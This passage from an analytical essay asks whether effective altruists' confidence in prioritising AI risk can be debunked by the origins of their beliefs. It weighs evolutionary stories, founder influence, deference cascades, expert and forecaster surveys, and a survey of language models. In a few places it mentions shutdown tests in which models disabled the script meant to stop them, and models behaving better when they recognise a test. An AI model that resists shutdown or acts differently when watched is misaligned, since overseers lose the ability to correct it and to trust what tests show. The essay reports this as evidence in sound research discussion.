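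Fenwick also offered rival stories. Evolution might have favoured pessimists because they notice dangers that optimists miss, or agnostics because thinking about the distant future takes effort and would have brought our ancestors no benefit. Fenwick didn't believe these stories either, but they debunk the opposing views about as well as Buhler's debunks optimism.

Buhler answered that there had trivially been some selection for optimism, since people who felt hopeful about humanity's future would have had more children, other things equal. He thought what mattered was how strong this effect was compared with any selection for getting such questions right. He also found it hard to see how believing in saving humanity and increasing its numbers would not help people reproduce more than the opposite belief. Fenwick replied that optimistic longtermists might be so busy preventing extinction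 that they had fewer children. The whole exercise seemed absurd to Fenwick, because there was no reason to think that our ancestors inherited beliefs about the far future.

Buhler offered a partial answer, as a question, at the end of the exchange. Evolution may not need to have selected for views about the far future, because a general attachment to survival and children could bias people as soon as they considered the subject. Kahane similarly thinks a debunker doesn't have to establish a particular evolutionary story, as long as some such story is likely to be true.

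But Fenwick also pointed out, as counter-evidence, that many people feel that creating extra happy people is neither good nor bad. Philosophers usually treat this as the intuitive view, which longtermists must argue against. Buhler set these people aside because most of them aren't longtermists. That seems a mistake, because evolution shaped them too, and a strong bias in favour of more people should show up in their intuitions. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, argues that such empirical details matter even to arguments that target morality as a whole. They should matter at least as much when the target is a single belief that few people have considered.

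The story fits AI especially badly. Commenting on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), MacAskill wrote that in most scenarios where AI disempowers humanity, the human species survives, and that in nearly all of them AI still spreads into space. On this view, AI safety is about who guides the future, and an urge to have children doesn't explain why someone would prefer that humans guide it. Loyalty to our own species might, but Fenwick's complaint applies here, because that explanation took no research to think of.

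Buhler himself doubted that his argument would lead to good discussions. He suggested it might work better to show longtermists important considerations they had missed, so that they would question their ability to weigh everything. A later essay in Buhler's sequence, *On Cluelessness*, discusses this problem of unawareness.

### Whether judgment calls are suspect in general

Chappell's general case against debunking applies here too. He objected that if justified beliefs can't depend on judgment calls, we can't even justify believing that the external world exists. Buhler replied that he had never ruled out judgment calls and only wanted to know whether these were reliable.

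Chappell doubted that we can judge whether a source of belief is reliable without first deciding what is true. For example, a pressure towards believing that more people would be good is unreliable only if more people would not be good. Buhler then imagined Alice, who believes that more people would be good entirely because the belief helped her ancestors reproduce. He said that even if she is right, she is right by luck. Chappell answered that nobody reasons their way to their most basic starting points, so Buhler's objection would discredit all of them.

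Buhler next asked what two people should do if they have laid out every consideration and still disagree. He thought they could only ask whether either person's judgment tracks the truth. Chappell thought there was probably nothing left to discuss. In his view, each could reasonably keep their own position, though at most one would be right, and he accepted that luck would play some part in who was right.

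Anthony DiGiovanni, another commenter, thought that claims about our effect on total welfare across the cosmos are extraordinary and need to meet a high standard. He would represent uncertainty about that effect with a range of probabilities, because picking a precise number within it is arbitrary and goes beyond the evidence. Chappell replied that high standards don't automatically favour suspending judgment, which is better than judging badly but worse than judging well. He thought it would take far more than a debunking argument to overturn the judgment that it would be bad if everyone died.

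That judgment seems secure, but it may not be the one in dispute. A commenter called JoA pointed out that "everyone dies" combines the deaths of people now alive with the absence of future people. Longtermists care mainly about the second, and JoA thought it much more reasonable to be agnostic about that. Chappell accepted that he had meant both. Much of our confidence in the judgment may come from the deaths of people now alive, which don't depend on the long-run future.

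Buhler didn't claim his argument was strong enough to refute optimistic longtermism. He also said it doesn't support pessimists, who think a larger future would be worse. Agnosticism may be the right response, and it would still matter in practice, because an agnostic can't count trillions of future lives as a benefit of AI safety.

### From evolution to the founders

Buhler's posts are about evolution and don't discuss the movement's founders. The following argument is a reconstruction that applies the same structure to them:

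1. Whether AI deserves a top share of altruistic effort depends on weighings that argument and evidence don't settle.
2. The founders' influence explains why effective altruists weigh things as they do.
3. That influence would have led them to weigh things this way whether or not it was correct.
4. So members with no independent reason to trust these weighings should be less confident in the AI priority.

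A member of the movement can usually answer the ordinary argument from origins by saying that the published arguments support the AI priority, whoever first believed in it. That reply doesn't help against this version if the published arguments leave the ranking of causes open and the founders' influence settles it.

The second premise is also easier to investigate than a claim about prehistory. Beliefs don't have to be heritable to be socially influenced, and much of the movement's early correspondence survives. But we still have to show that the influence affected how members weigh arguments, not just which ones they heard.

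Hutchinson gives a recent example of how hard it is to separate causes from reasons. She thinks longtermists have shifted some of their attention from human extinction to other dangers, such as a few people using AI to gain extreme power. She lists good reasons for the shift, including signs that AI systems understand human goals better than people once expected. But she also lists causes that might have changed people's views without justifying the change. Turmoil on OpenAI's board made the pursuit of power more vivid, and the growing coalition concerned about AI finds concentrated power more plausible than extinction. She is inclined to follow the shift, but worries that she is partly deferring to the "general zeitgeist".

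Her example supports the idea that social influence affects how longtermists weigh risks, but it fits poorly with the idea that the founders' convictions fixed the movement's judgments. Many of those convictions were about extinction, and longtermists have since moved away from that focus. Members may be influenced more by the people around them today than by the movement's founders.

### The philosophical inputs

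Marcus Davis, who runs the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reaches a similar conclusion without asking where anyone's beliefs came from. In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025), he accepts that it is better to save 100 lives than 10. But to choose between malaria nets, better conditions for hens and preventing pandemics, people have to decide how much animals count compared with humans, how much the future counts, and whether many small chances of harm can outweigh one serious harm. Nearly every philosophical argument about these questions has a counterargument.

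Davis's clearest example comes from Beckstead's thesis. Beckstead tested five views about the value of creating people against twelve cases and marked in a table where each view had implausible implications. Every view had at least one. He preferred the "unrestricted" view, which had the fewest, but acknowledged that the marks reflected his own judgment and that different cases might have favored a different view. Davis doubts that anyone could be 90% sure of a view on evidence like this. People who accepted the conclusion without seeing the table may not know how much it depends on judgment.

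People who are unsure which moral theory is right also need a way to combine the theories they find plausible. Davis compared ways of doing this with a tool that treats each theory as a party in a parliament, with seats in proportion to its probability. He kept the probabilities and the facts the same and changed only the decision method. Depending on the method, global health, animal welfare or the prevention of global catastrophes received at least 75% of the money, and sometimes nearly all of it. Adding a tenth project to a list of nine substantially changed the results under one voting method.

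One popular method weights each theory by multiplying its probability by how much is at stake if it is true. Davis considers someone who gives a moral theory a probability of 10%, and gives 0.1% to a version that recommends the same acts but on which 100,000 times as much is at stake. The first contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the total, and the second contributes 0.001 × 100,000 = 100. The second therefore has a thousand times as much influence, even though the person considers it a hundred times less likely.

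Davis regards a philosophical argument for any such method as weaker evidence than a single randomised trial, and effective altruists rarely trust a single trial. He still thinks some charities are worse than others, such as one that saves fewer lives for the same money. But he wants people to be less confident that any cause is the best one. His doubts apply to global health and animal welfare as much as to AI, and he takes them as a reason to spread money across causes.

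In *July '25 EA Newsletter Poll*, Tremlett (2025) responded that "there is no neutral position", because anyone who wants to act has to choose a cause first. That is true of a person choosing a career, but it doesn't justify being confident in the choice. If Davis is right, members who were very confident in prioritizing AI risk were overconfident whatever the founders believed. We could then identify the mistake without knowing the history, though the history would help explain it.

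### Small probabilities of enormous stakes

Some longtermists argue that we don't need to settle these questions, because even a small chance of enormous stakes is enough to justify acting. The philosopher David Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad (2025) describes a critic who says that a claim about the future is implausible and lacks evidence. The defender doesn't dispute this directly, but replies that the claim deserves a probability of, say, 1%, and that this is enough.

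His main example is the "time of perils" hypothesis. Versions of it that imply an enormously valuable future typically claim that:

- existential risk is very high now, perhaps 10–20% this century
- it will fall sharply within a few centuries
- it will fall by a factor of ten thousand or a hundred thousand
- it will then stay low for a million years or more

If the risk stays at 10% a century, humanity can expect to last only about ten more centuries, so surviving this one isn't astronomically valuable. If the risk falls to one in a million per century, humanity can expect to last about 100 million years.

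Thorstad objects that most detailed claims about the far future must have tiny probabilities, because they exclude one another. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, and would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The time of perils may be more plausible, but he thinks its defenders have to show that it deserves a probability anywhere near 1%.

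He also warns against using the gambit repeatedly. Suppose that work on AI would be a million times better than malaria nets if three doubtful assumptions all held, and worthless otherwise. If each assumption independently has a 1% chance of being true, the first reduces the expected advantage to a factor of ten thousand, the second reduces it to a hundred, and the third eliminates it. Some longtermists start with much larger numbers. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, considers a future of 10⁵² people, and Thorstad quotes the blogger's reasoning that even a 0.01% chance of this gives 10⁴⁸ people in expectation.

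Chappell, one of the writers Thorstad criticises, replied that he had only been explaining how expected value works, and that his 1% was an illustration for readers who already found a similar figure reasonable. He also thought the time of carols was far less credible than the time of perils. That seems right, since people will presumably try to reduce existential risk, whereas nobody is trying to bring about the carols. But this comparison doesn't establish whether the time of perils deserves a probability of 1% or a trillionth of that. If 1% seems modest to a member mainly because everyone they know uses similar numbers, the argument about founders applies to that number.

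### Counting only people alive now

Someone who cares only about people alive today can ignore most of these disputes. Of the four claims in the time of perils hypothesis, they need only the first, that the danger is high now. They don't need to know whether a galactic civilisation would be happy, or what would replace us. Buhler also tentatively favours leaving long-term effects out of the calculation, though he uses this to defend helping animals in the near term.

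| Input | What could correct a mistake | Needed if only people alive now count? |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of an AI catastrophe | Tests of AI models; records of nearer forecasts | Yes |
| How much extra work reduces it | Experience with current models, in part | Yes |
| How many living people it would kill | Very little before it happens | Yes |
| Whether the long-run future is good | Nothing yet | No |
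| Whether the risk later falls and stays low | Very little | No |
| How much future people count | Arguments from cases, which trouble every view | No, since their weight is set at zero |

Giving future people no weight is itself a disputed moral judgment. But anyone who does so has fewer judgments left to defend, and most of those are empirical, so the founders' history is mainly a reason to doubt that person's probability estimates.

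The disadvantage is that spending on AI risk is no longer better by an enormous margin. Thorstad quotes Greaves and MacAskill's suggestion that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If such a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting it saves 80,000 lives in expectation. If a malaria charity can save a life for $5,000, the same billion would save 200,000 people, so it would be better spent on malaria. But if the chance is 1 in 10,000, the spending on AI saves 800,000 lives in expectation, four times as many as the malaria charity.

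Even that lead depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. MacAskill thinks there may be an 80% chance that our species survives beyond 2100 if AI disempowers humanity. If nobody died in those cases and everybody died in the rest, the 800,000 would fall to 160,000, and malaria would be ahead again. (Many people could die even if the species survived, and losing control of our future would be bad for the survivors too.) A longtermist who thinks work on AI is a million times better than the alternative could overestimate its chance of success by a factor of a thousand and still rank it first. With these figures, a fivefold overestimate would reverse the ranking for someone who counts only the living.

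## Whether people outside the founders' influence reach the same judgment

When a fivefold error in the estimated risk can reverse a ranking, a member who distrusts their own estimate has good reason to check other people's. If people whom EA's founders haven't influenced study AI and arrive at similar numbers, the founders' convictions can't explain the agreement, and the argument from origins is much weaker. But the estimates a member is most likely to hear may all come, directly or indirectly, from the same small group.

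### How a few opinions come to look like many

In the EA Forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that only a small fraction of the people who reported AI timelines, or estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, had worked them out for themselves. Clarke suspected that the rest were adjusting to one another's answers as though each were an independent finding, when all of them might go back to the same ten or so people. Clarke warned that members could then feel that the question was nearly settled just because they kept hearing the same views, and thought that discussions of the chance of doom might have the same problem.

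The mistake here is double counting. Suppose a researcher writes a report good enough to multiply a reader's odds on its conclusion by 3, and ten people adopt that conclusion. If a student hears it from all ten and multiplies by 3 each time, the student's odds rise by a factor of 59,049, when they should rise only by a factor of 3.

One commenter on Clarke's post, Evan Gaensbauer, remembered hearing from over a dozen people in 2018 that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. They had heard it from clever people they trusted. Gaensbauer asked a couple of those clever people, who had heard it from others like them and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. He turned out to be right about a year later. So a belief with a single source can be good, but the dozen people were only as reliable as Hassabis.

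Another commenter described a kind of deference that is harder to notice. Somebody says AI is a certain number of years away and gives technical reasons. The listener believes they are weighing the reasons, but is using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. Clarke admitted to doing this "loads".

Clarke also launched a survey asking people whose timelines they deferred to, and 91 forum users answered. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, each given at least twice as often as any other. Next came Yudkowsky, Christiano, Karnofsky and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The list is short, as Clarke feared, but it doesn't consist mainly of the movement's founders. The respondents were volunteers, and some may have overstated how independently they had formed their views.

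Deference can produce a false consensus even when everyone reasons well. Richardson, Davis and Keil describe a standard experiment in *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*. An urn contains red and blue balls, 80% one colour and 20% the other, but nobody knows which colour is more common. Each person in turn privately draws a ball and then announces a guess about the more common colour. If the first two people say red, the third should say red even after drawing a blue ball, because two draws outweigh one. The fourth person is in the same position, and so is everyone after that. Economists call this an information cascade.

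An observer learns nothing new from the announcements after the first two. Even if a thousand people say red, the evidence is still two red draws, which make a red majority 16 times as likely as a blue one. If people with evenly balanced evidence go with their own draw, the group will settle on the wrong colour about 6% of the time, however large it is. That is better than the 20% error rate of one person guessing alone, but much worse than a thousand people could do by pooling their draws.

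Richardson and colleagues point out that deferring can also make a group more accurate, for example if only the first speakers know the subject. They review evidence that people often miss the problem. In one urn experiment, participants trusted a unanimous group just as much when its members had heard each other's guesses as when they hadn't.

### Counting independent opinions

A formula from statistics shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a crowd. Suppose that n people estimate the same quantity, that their errors are typically the same size, with variance σ², and that the average correlation between two people's errors is ρ. The error of their average then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m fully independent people would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent people that the group is worth:

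effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 people whose errors correlate at 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about two.

| People | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

As the group grows, the effective number of independent judgments approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between members' errors. At a correlation of 0.5, adding a 101st member barely makes the average more accurate. Instead adding one outsider whose errors are no larger than any member's and unrelated to the group's raises the effective number from about two to about three.

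The formula concerns correlated errors, and agreement alone doesn't show that errors are correlated. A hundred accountants who separately add up the same column of figures should all get the same total. Nobody knows the right answer about AI risk, so nobody can measure the errors or calculate ρ. We can only ask where each group got its views and who chose to answer.

### Surveys of AI researchers

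AI researchers are the obvious outsiders to ask. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that one version of the main question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who received it gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Two other versions, one about losing control of AI and one limited to the next hundred years, had medians of 5% or 10%.

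Few of these researchers belong to EA, but the questionnaire had closer ties to the movement, since Open Philanthropy helped fund it. Several critics interviewed for Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* thought the survey made extinction look like a more serious possibility than it is. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many were written from a doomer's perspective. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, complained that the survey left out AI ethics conferences.

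If many sceptics stayed away as Dietterich did, the median would be too high. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Katja Grace, who led it, replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of the people who answered one question reached the end. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents with little reason to care, those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

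That check is good evidence that worried researchers didn't create the result by volunteering in large numbers. But respondents who have barely thought about the subject may not have a considered view of it, and their 5% may just mean "unlikely". Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' median estimate of existential risk from AI fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the question came with examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but the wording may affect their answers too.

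The respondents most independent of the movement tend to know the arguments least. Those who had thought more about AI's risks gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, but they may have learned about the subject from people in the founders' circle, and they may have kept reading because the first arguments persuaded them. The same survey asked other respondents how much people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

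*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a larger survey, conducted in June and July 2024, with 4,260 usable responses from researchers who had recently published AI papers. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk, and another 4.0% concerned alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Most of the researchers (87%) thought the benefits of AI were at least as large as its risks.

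This survey also had problems with who answered. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Only about 4% of the people invited gave usable responses. People who found talk of extinction embarrassing might be more willing to answer a survey about responsible innovation, just as worried people might be more willing to answer one about the future of AI. O'Donovan and colleagues are also critical of the focus on existential risk, so neither team was neutral about the question.

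The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance that AI will end in disaster and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. But if most researchers responded to a 5% chance as effective altruists do, we would expect more than one answer in thirty to name existential risk. The surveys therefore give some support to the claim that the risk is more than trivial, but very little to the claim that AI researchers generally share effective altruism's focus on it.

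### Forecasters and specialists

People who are good at forecasting might estimate AI risk better than people who are good at building AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records on geopolitical questions, and for specialists in AI and other dangers. From June to October they exchanged arguments, with incentives to be accurate and to give explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the medians as 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% for people who studied existential risk in general.

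After months of discussion, the AI experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The AI experts were also more likely to have attended an EA meetup (42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters). We would expect this pattern if the movement's influence raises people's estimates, but also if knowing a lot about AI makes people worried and then leads them to such meetups. The nuclear and biological experts are slight evidence against the second explanation. They presumably had no special knowledge of AI, but their median was still about five times the superforecasters'.

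The superforecasters are probably the best example of a well-informed group outside the founders' influence, and they put the chance of extinction from AI at only 0.38%. But they earned their reputations on questions that were resolved within months or a few years. Their estimate also isn't directly comparable with the researchers' 5%, which includes permanent disempowerment. And even a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

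The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical participants, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute chose people who disagreed, so the gap is wider than it would be between typical specialists and typical forecasters. But it shows that informed people can study the same question and reach estimates more than a hundredfold apart.

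Since 2025 the institute has also run a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents it as an attempt to find out what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public believe about AI, and why. A survey in May and June 2026 defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of such a catastrophe from AI, depending on how fast AI improves before 2030:

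| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The 10% estimate is conditional on the rapid scenario, and quoting it without that condition would be a mistake. Someone who considered only these two scenarios and gave the rapid one a probability of 20% would have an overall estimate of 3.6% for 2100.

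A survey of the same panel in April and May 2026 is more useful for judging the founders' influence because it repeated a question from nine months earlier. Panelists rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half of the gap between them. The superforecasters' median forecast for human-level AI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

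This is fairly strong evidence that people don't need a connection to EA to expect AI to matter enormously. The superforecasters had once been more doubtful than the experts, and they changed their minds while AI was improving quickly. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the experts gave 62%, but the panelists were mostly thinking of cyberattacks and failures of critical infrastructure. A person could expect several such events and still think AI will never threaten humanity as a whole.

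Independent judgments are also harder to find than they were in 2022. By 2026 most people who follow AI closely had probably heard the arguments for worrying about it, many of which began with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Their views still have some value, since they could have rejected the arguments, but we will learn less from new panels about what people would conclude if they started from scratch.

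### What one talk can do

A small study from 2026 shows that a single speaker can quickly change an audience's views. In March, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his and Yudkowsky's book. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event. Kestin and Soares (2026) matched their answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

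Their question used the wording of the 2023 researcher survey, but told people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. People chose from ranges of probabilities. The median answer was in the 40–60% range before the event and in the 60–80% range afterwards. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. The people who knew least about the subject moved the most:

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
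|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

People who choose to spend an evening on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical, and their starting median was ten times that of the AI researchers. The 70% figure is therefore almost no evidence of what the public thinks. The changes are more interesting, because the four groups had similar estimates when they arrived and diverged only after the talk.

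Newcomers should have moved most if Soares gave the audience good evidence, because people who already knew the evidence had less to learn. They should also have moved most if they were deferring to a confident speaker. Repeating the event with an equally skilled sceptic would help to separate these explanations. If newcomers moved about 12 points towards whichever speaker they heard, their agreement with Soares would be poor evidence that he is right.

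In either case, the audience became less independent. Anyone who treated the 89 answers given after the talk as 89 separate assessments would count parts of Soares's case many times. The same problem arises with a university group whose members all began with the same introductory talk, even if they have never heard of the movement's founders.

### What language models repeat

A survey of language models shows even more clearly that a large sample can provide little evidence. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question that researchers had answered in 2023 (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

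Kauk doesn't think the models' estimates were independent. They probably reflect an average of what people had written about AI, including the published results of expert surveys. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If the models' errors correlate at 0.9, all 241 models are equivalent to about 1.1 independent opinions. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, did give higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. That might reflect better self-knowledge or different training data.

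The survey also suggests a new way for opinions to reinforce themselves. Researchers answer 5% or 10% in a survey, models learn those numbers from reports of it, and people who ask a chatbot about AI risk are told about 10%. If those people later answer a survey, their answers will seem to confirm the first one. Someone who asked five chatbots might also mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

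### Evidence that anyone can check

A finding can be independent of the founders even when the person who reports it isn't. If a close friend of Yudkowsky's ran one of the shutdown tests, a sceptic could run it again, reword the instructions, or check whether the model misunderstood them. A careful repetition by somebody who expected it to fail would add a good deal to the evidence, far more than a thousand people who read about the test and find it alarming.

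An effective altruist can therefore depend less on the movement by asking which of their beliefs rest on observations that an unsympathetic person could check. They don't need to find a community that has never heard of effective altruism. The shutdown tests are much more useful than the models' stated 10% for the same reason. What a model writes about extinction may only repeat its training data, whereas the tests record what the model itself does with a shutdown mechanism.

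Measurements of AI ability are the easiest to check. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. When the panel's spring survey opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8 METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3.1 hours. Most of the progress expected for the year had arrived within three weeks of the survey's opening, and the score didn't depend on EA's history or anyone's upbringing.

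Such results support the claim that AI is becoming very capable, but they don't show whether it will be dangerous. The shutdown tests are more relevant to the danger, but they don't show how often models would resist shutdown outside a test, or whether more capable models would resist more or less often. Estimating the probability of catastrophe from the tests still takes judgment, and members of one community may make the same mistakes in that judgment even if they all read the results correctly.

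Tests can also share errors. If models behave better when they recognise a test, ten teams that use easily recognisable tests will all be too optimistic, and comparing their results won't expose the error. If researchers reward models for looking dangerous in contrived situations, ten teams may all be too pessimistic. Having other teams repeat a test corrects one team's mistakes, but a flaw in the method can only be corrected by using a different kind of test. A reassuring result also needs an explanation. A model may do no harm because it has no tendency to, or because it isn't yet capable enough. In the second case, the result will stop being reassuring as models improve.

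### From risk to priority

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the size of the risk. Surveys have rarely asked outsiders whether extra work reduces it, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

In the 2023 survey, which came closest to testing this, Grace and colleagues found that 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had. A majority also thought it was an important problem that advanced AI might give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. But respondents didn't generally think working on this problem now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and Grace and colleagues didn't ask them to compare it with work on malaria.

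Members of the public have agreed with stronger-sounding statements. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed. Respondents could easily call this a priority because they weren't asked what should get less money as a result.

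According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert on the panel attributed about 30% of the risk of global catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress is slow, and about two-thirds if it is rapid. A donor dividing money among catastrophic risks could use those figures, but would also need to know how much a given amount of spending reduces each risk. The figures don't help a donor choose between funding AI safety and improving conditions for hens.

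The disagreement among outsiders is also large enough to change which donation saves more lives. For the donor who counts only people alive now, $1 billion spent on AI would save four times as many lives in expectation as the same amount given to the malaria charity, if it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting extinction. Suppose that chance assumed a 5% risk of extinction and shrinks in proportion to the risk. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the AI spending would save about 61,000 lives in expectation, and the malaria charity would save more than three times as many.

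## Whether sceptics can be debunked in the same way

If an argument about the origins of a belief can lower confidence that AI risk should be a priority, such an argument should also be able to lower confidence in rejecting that priority. Informed people's estimates of the risk from AI differ by more than a hundredfold, and each side is tempted to explain how the other came to be wrong. Some people who fear AI say that sceptics have money at stake or can't accept a strange conclusion. Some sceptics reply that the worriers have seen too many films or need to feel important.

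### A former believer's three biases

In 2019 an EA Forum writer who had once considered working in AI safety described three habits of thought that had made AI risk seem more real than it was.

One was the language used to describe computers. People trust a "self-driving car" as they would trust a cab driver, and expect it to think its way through an unfamiliar situation. Calling the same machine a "pre-driven car" makes it sound more like a bridge, which does what its builders designed it to do and fails clumsily in conditions they didn't foresee. The writer began rewriting sentences that treated computers as agents, saying, for example, that a fitted model's labels closely matched the ones people had given, rather than that a neural network had learned to recognise objects. None of the arguments for AI risk that the writer had found stayed convincing after this translation.

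Anyone can repeat this exercise, so it tests the arguments as well as explaining one person's belief. The findings of the shutdown tests still hold when reworded. "The fitted model produced commands that disabled the script for stopping it" is less dramatic than "the model resisted shutdown", but both describe a script that no longer works. An argument that depends on an AI wanting to live might not hold up as well when reworded.

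Another was the wish for significance. The writer's skills in mathematics and computer science already offered money, fun and respect, so the only thing left to want was cosmic importance, which work on existential risk promises. This motive is believable, but it could also have led to work on pandemics or nuclear war. It explains the choice of AI only because AI suited the writer's skills.

The third was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the number or scale one starts with. Longtermists write future populations as powers of ten but probabilities as percentages, and a percentage with thirty zeros after the decimal point looks absurd. So they let the stakes grow without limit while keeping the probability within a familiar range. The writer thought there was a good argument, so far only in rough draft, that AI safety work has less than a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of being effective. Even with 10⁵²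 future people at stake, the work would then save fewer than 100 lives in expectation.

The point about scales is good and supports Thorstad's complaint about claims that "only" need a probability of 1%. But a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ is lower than that of winning a one-in-a-million lottery eight times in a row, and it is hard to see what could justify such confidence about a field of research. Anchoring on astronomical numbers also can't explain the beliefs of people who never used them, and a commenter pointed out that extinction is bad on many moral views without such numbers.

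The writer presumably knows more about these motives than a stranger would. But people may be too ready to find unflattering explanations for views they have given up, and one person's account doesn't show that the same biases affected anyone else.

### Trauma, and a date in 2028

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 LessWrong post by Valentine, offers a darker explanation that covers a whole community. Valentine co-founded CFAR, an organisation that split off from Yudkowsky's institute to teach rationality, and reports having used fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug" until 2020.

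In the post, Valentine asks readers to suppose that many very clever people suffered some deprivation as infants, before they had any concept of a mother or of time. Their pain might affect how they see the whole world. An infant gets help by crying, and such an adult might "cry" by describing the world as horrifying. When friends agree that it is horrifying, this feels a little like being heard. But nobody has comforted the infant, so the descriptions have to get worse. Valentine compares the result to a Shepard tone, a looped sound that seems to rise in pitch forever.

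Valentine wasn't sure that any of this was happening, and accepted that AI poses a real problem. Valentine proposed waiting until January 2028. If disaster still felt about as imminent then as it did in 2025, the community should reconsider its focus on doom.

Commenters objected to that date for several reasons. One said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, so an uneventful 2028 would contradict few of their predictions. Another expected the next few years to look much the same whether AI was heading for disaster or about to stall. A third pointed out that slow progress is evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but hardly any evidence about how dangerous it will be. Valentine conceded that choosing a date was much harder than it had seemed.

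One commenter thought people could test now whether emotion drives the community, by comparing what it pays attention to with what would be useful. The commenter thought forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive were more exciting than useful, and that the reverse was true of interpretability research (working out what happens inside a neural network). A community driven by emotion should therefore pay too much attention to forecasts. The commenter's impression was that most people in AI safety fit this description, but that a second group thinks strategically.

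Somebody could check this by counting posts and working hours, without investigating anyone's childhood. But they would first have to decide how much attention forecasts deserve, which people disagree about. Even if people were clearly forecasting too much, that wouldn't be evidence of trauma in particular, because people also enjoy gossiping about forecasts.

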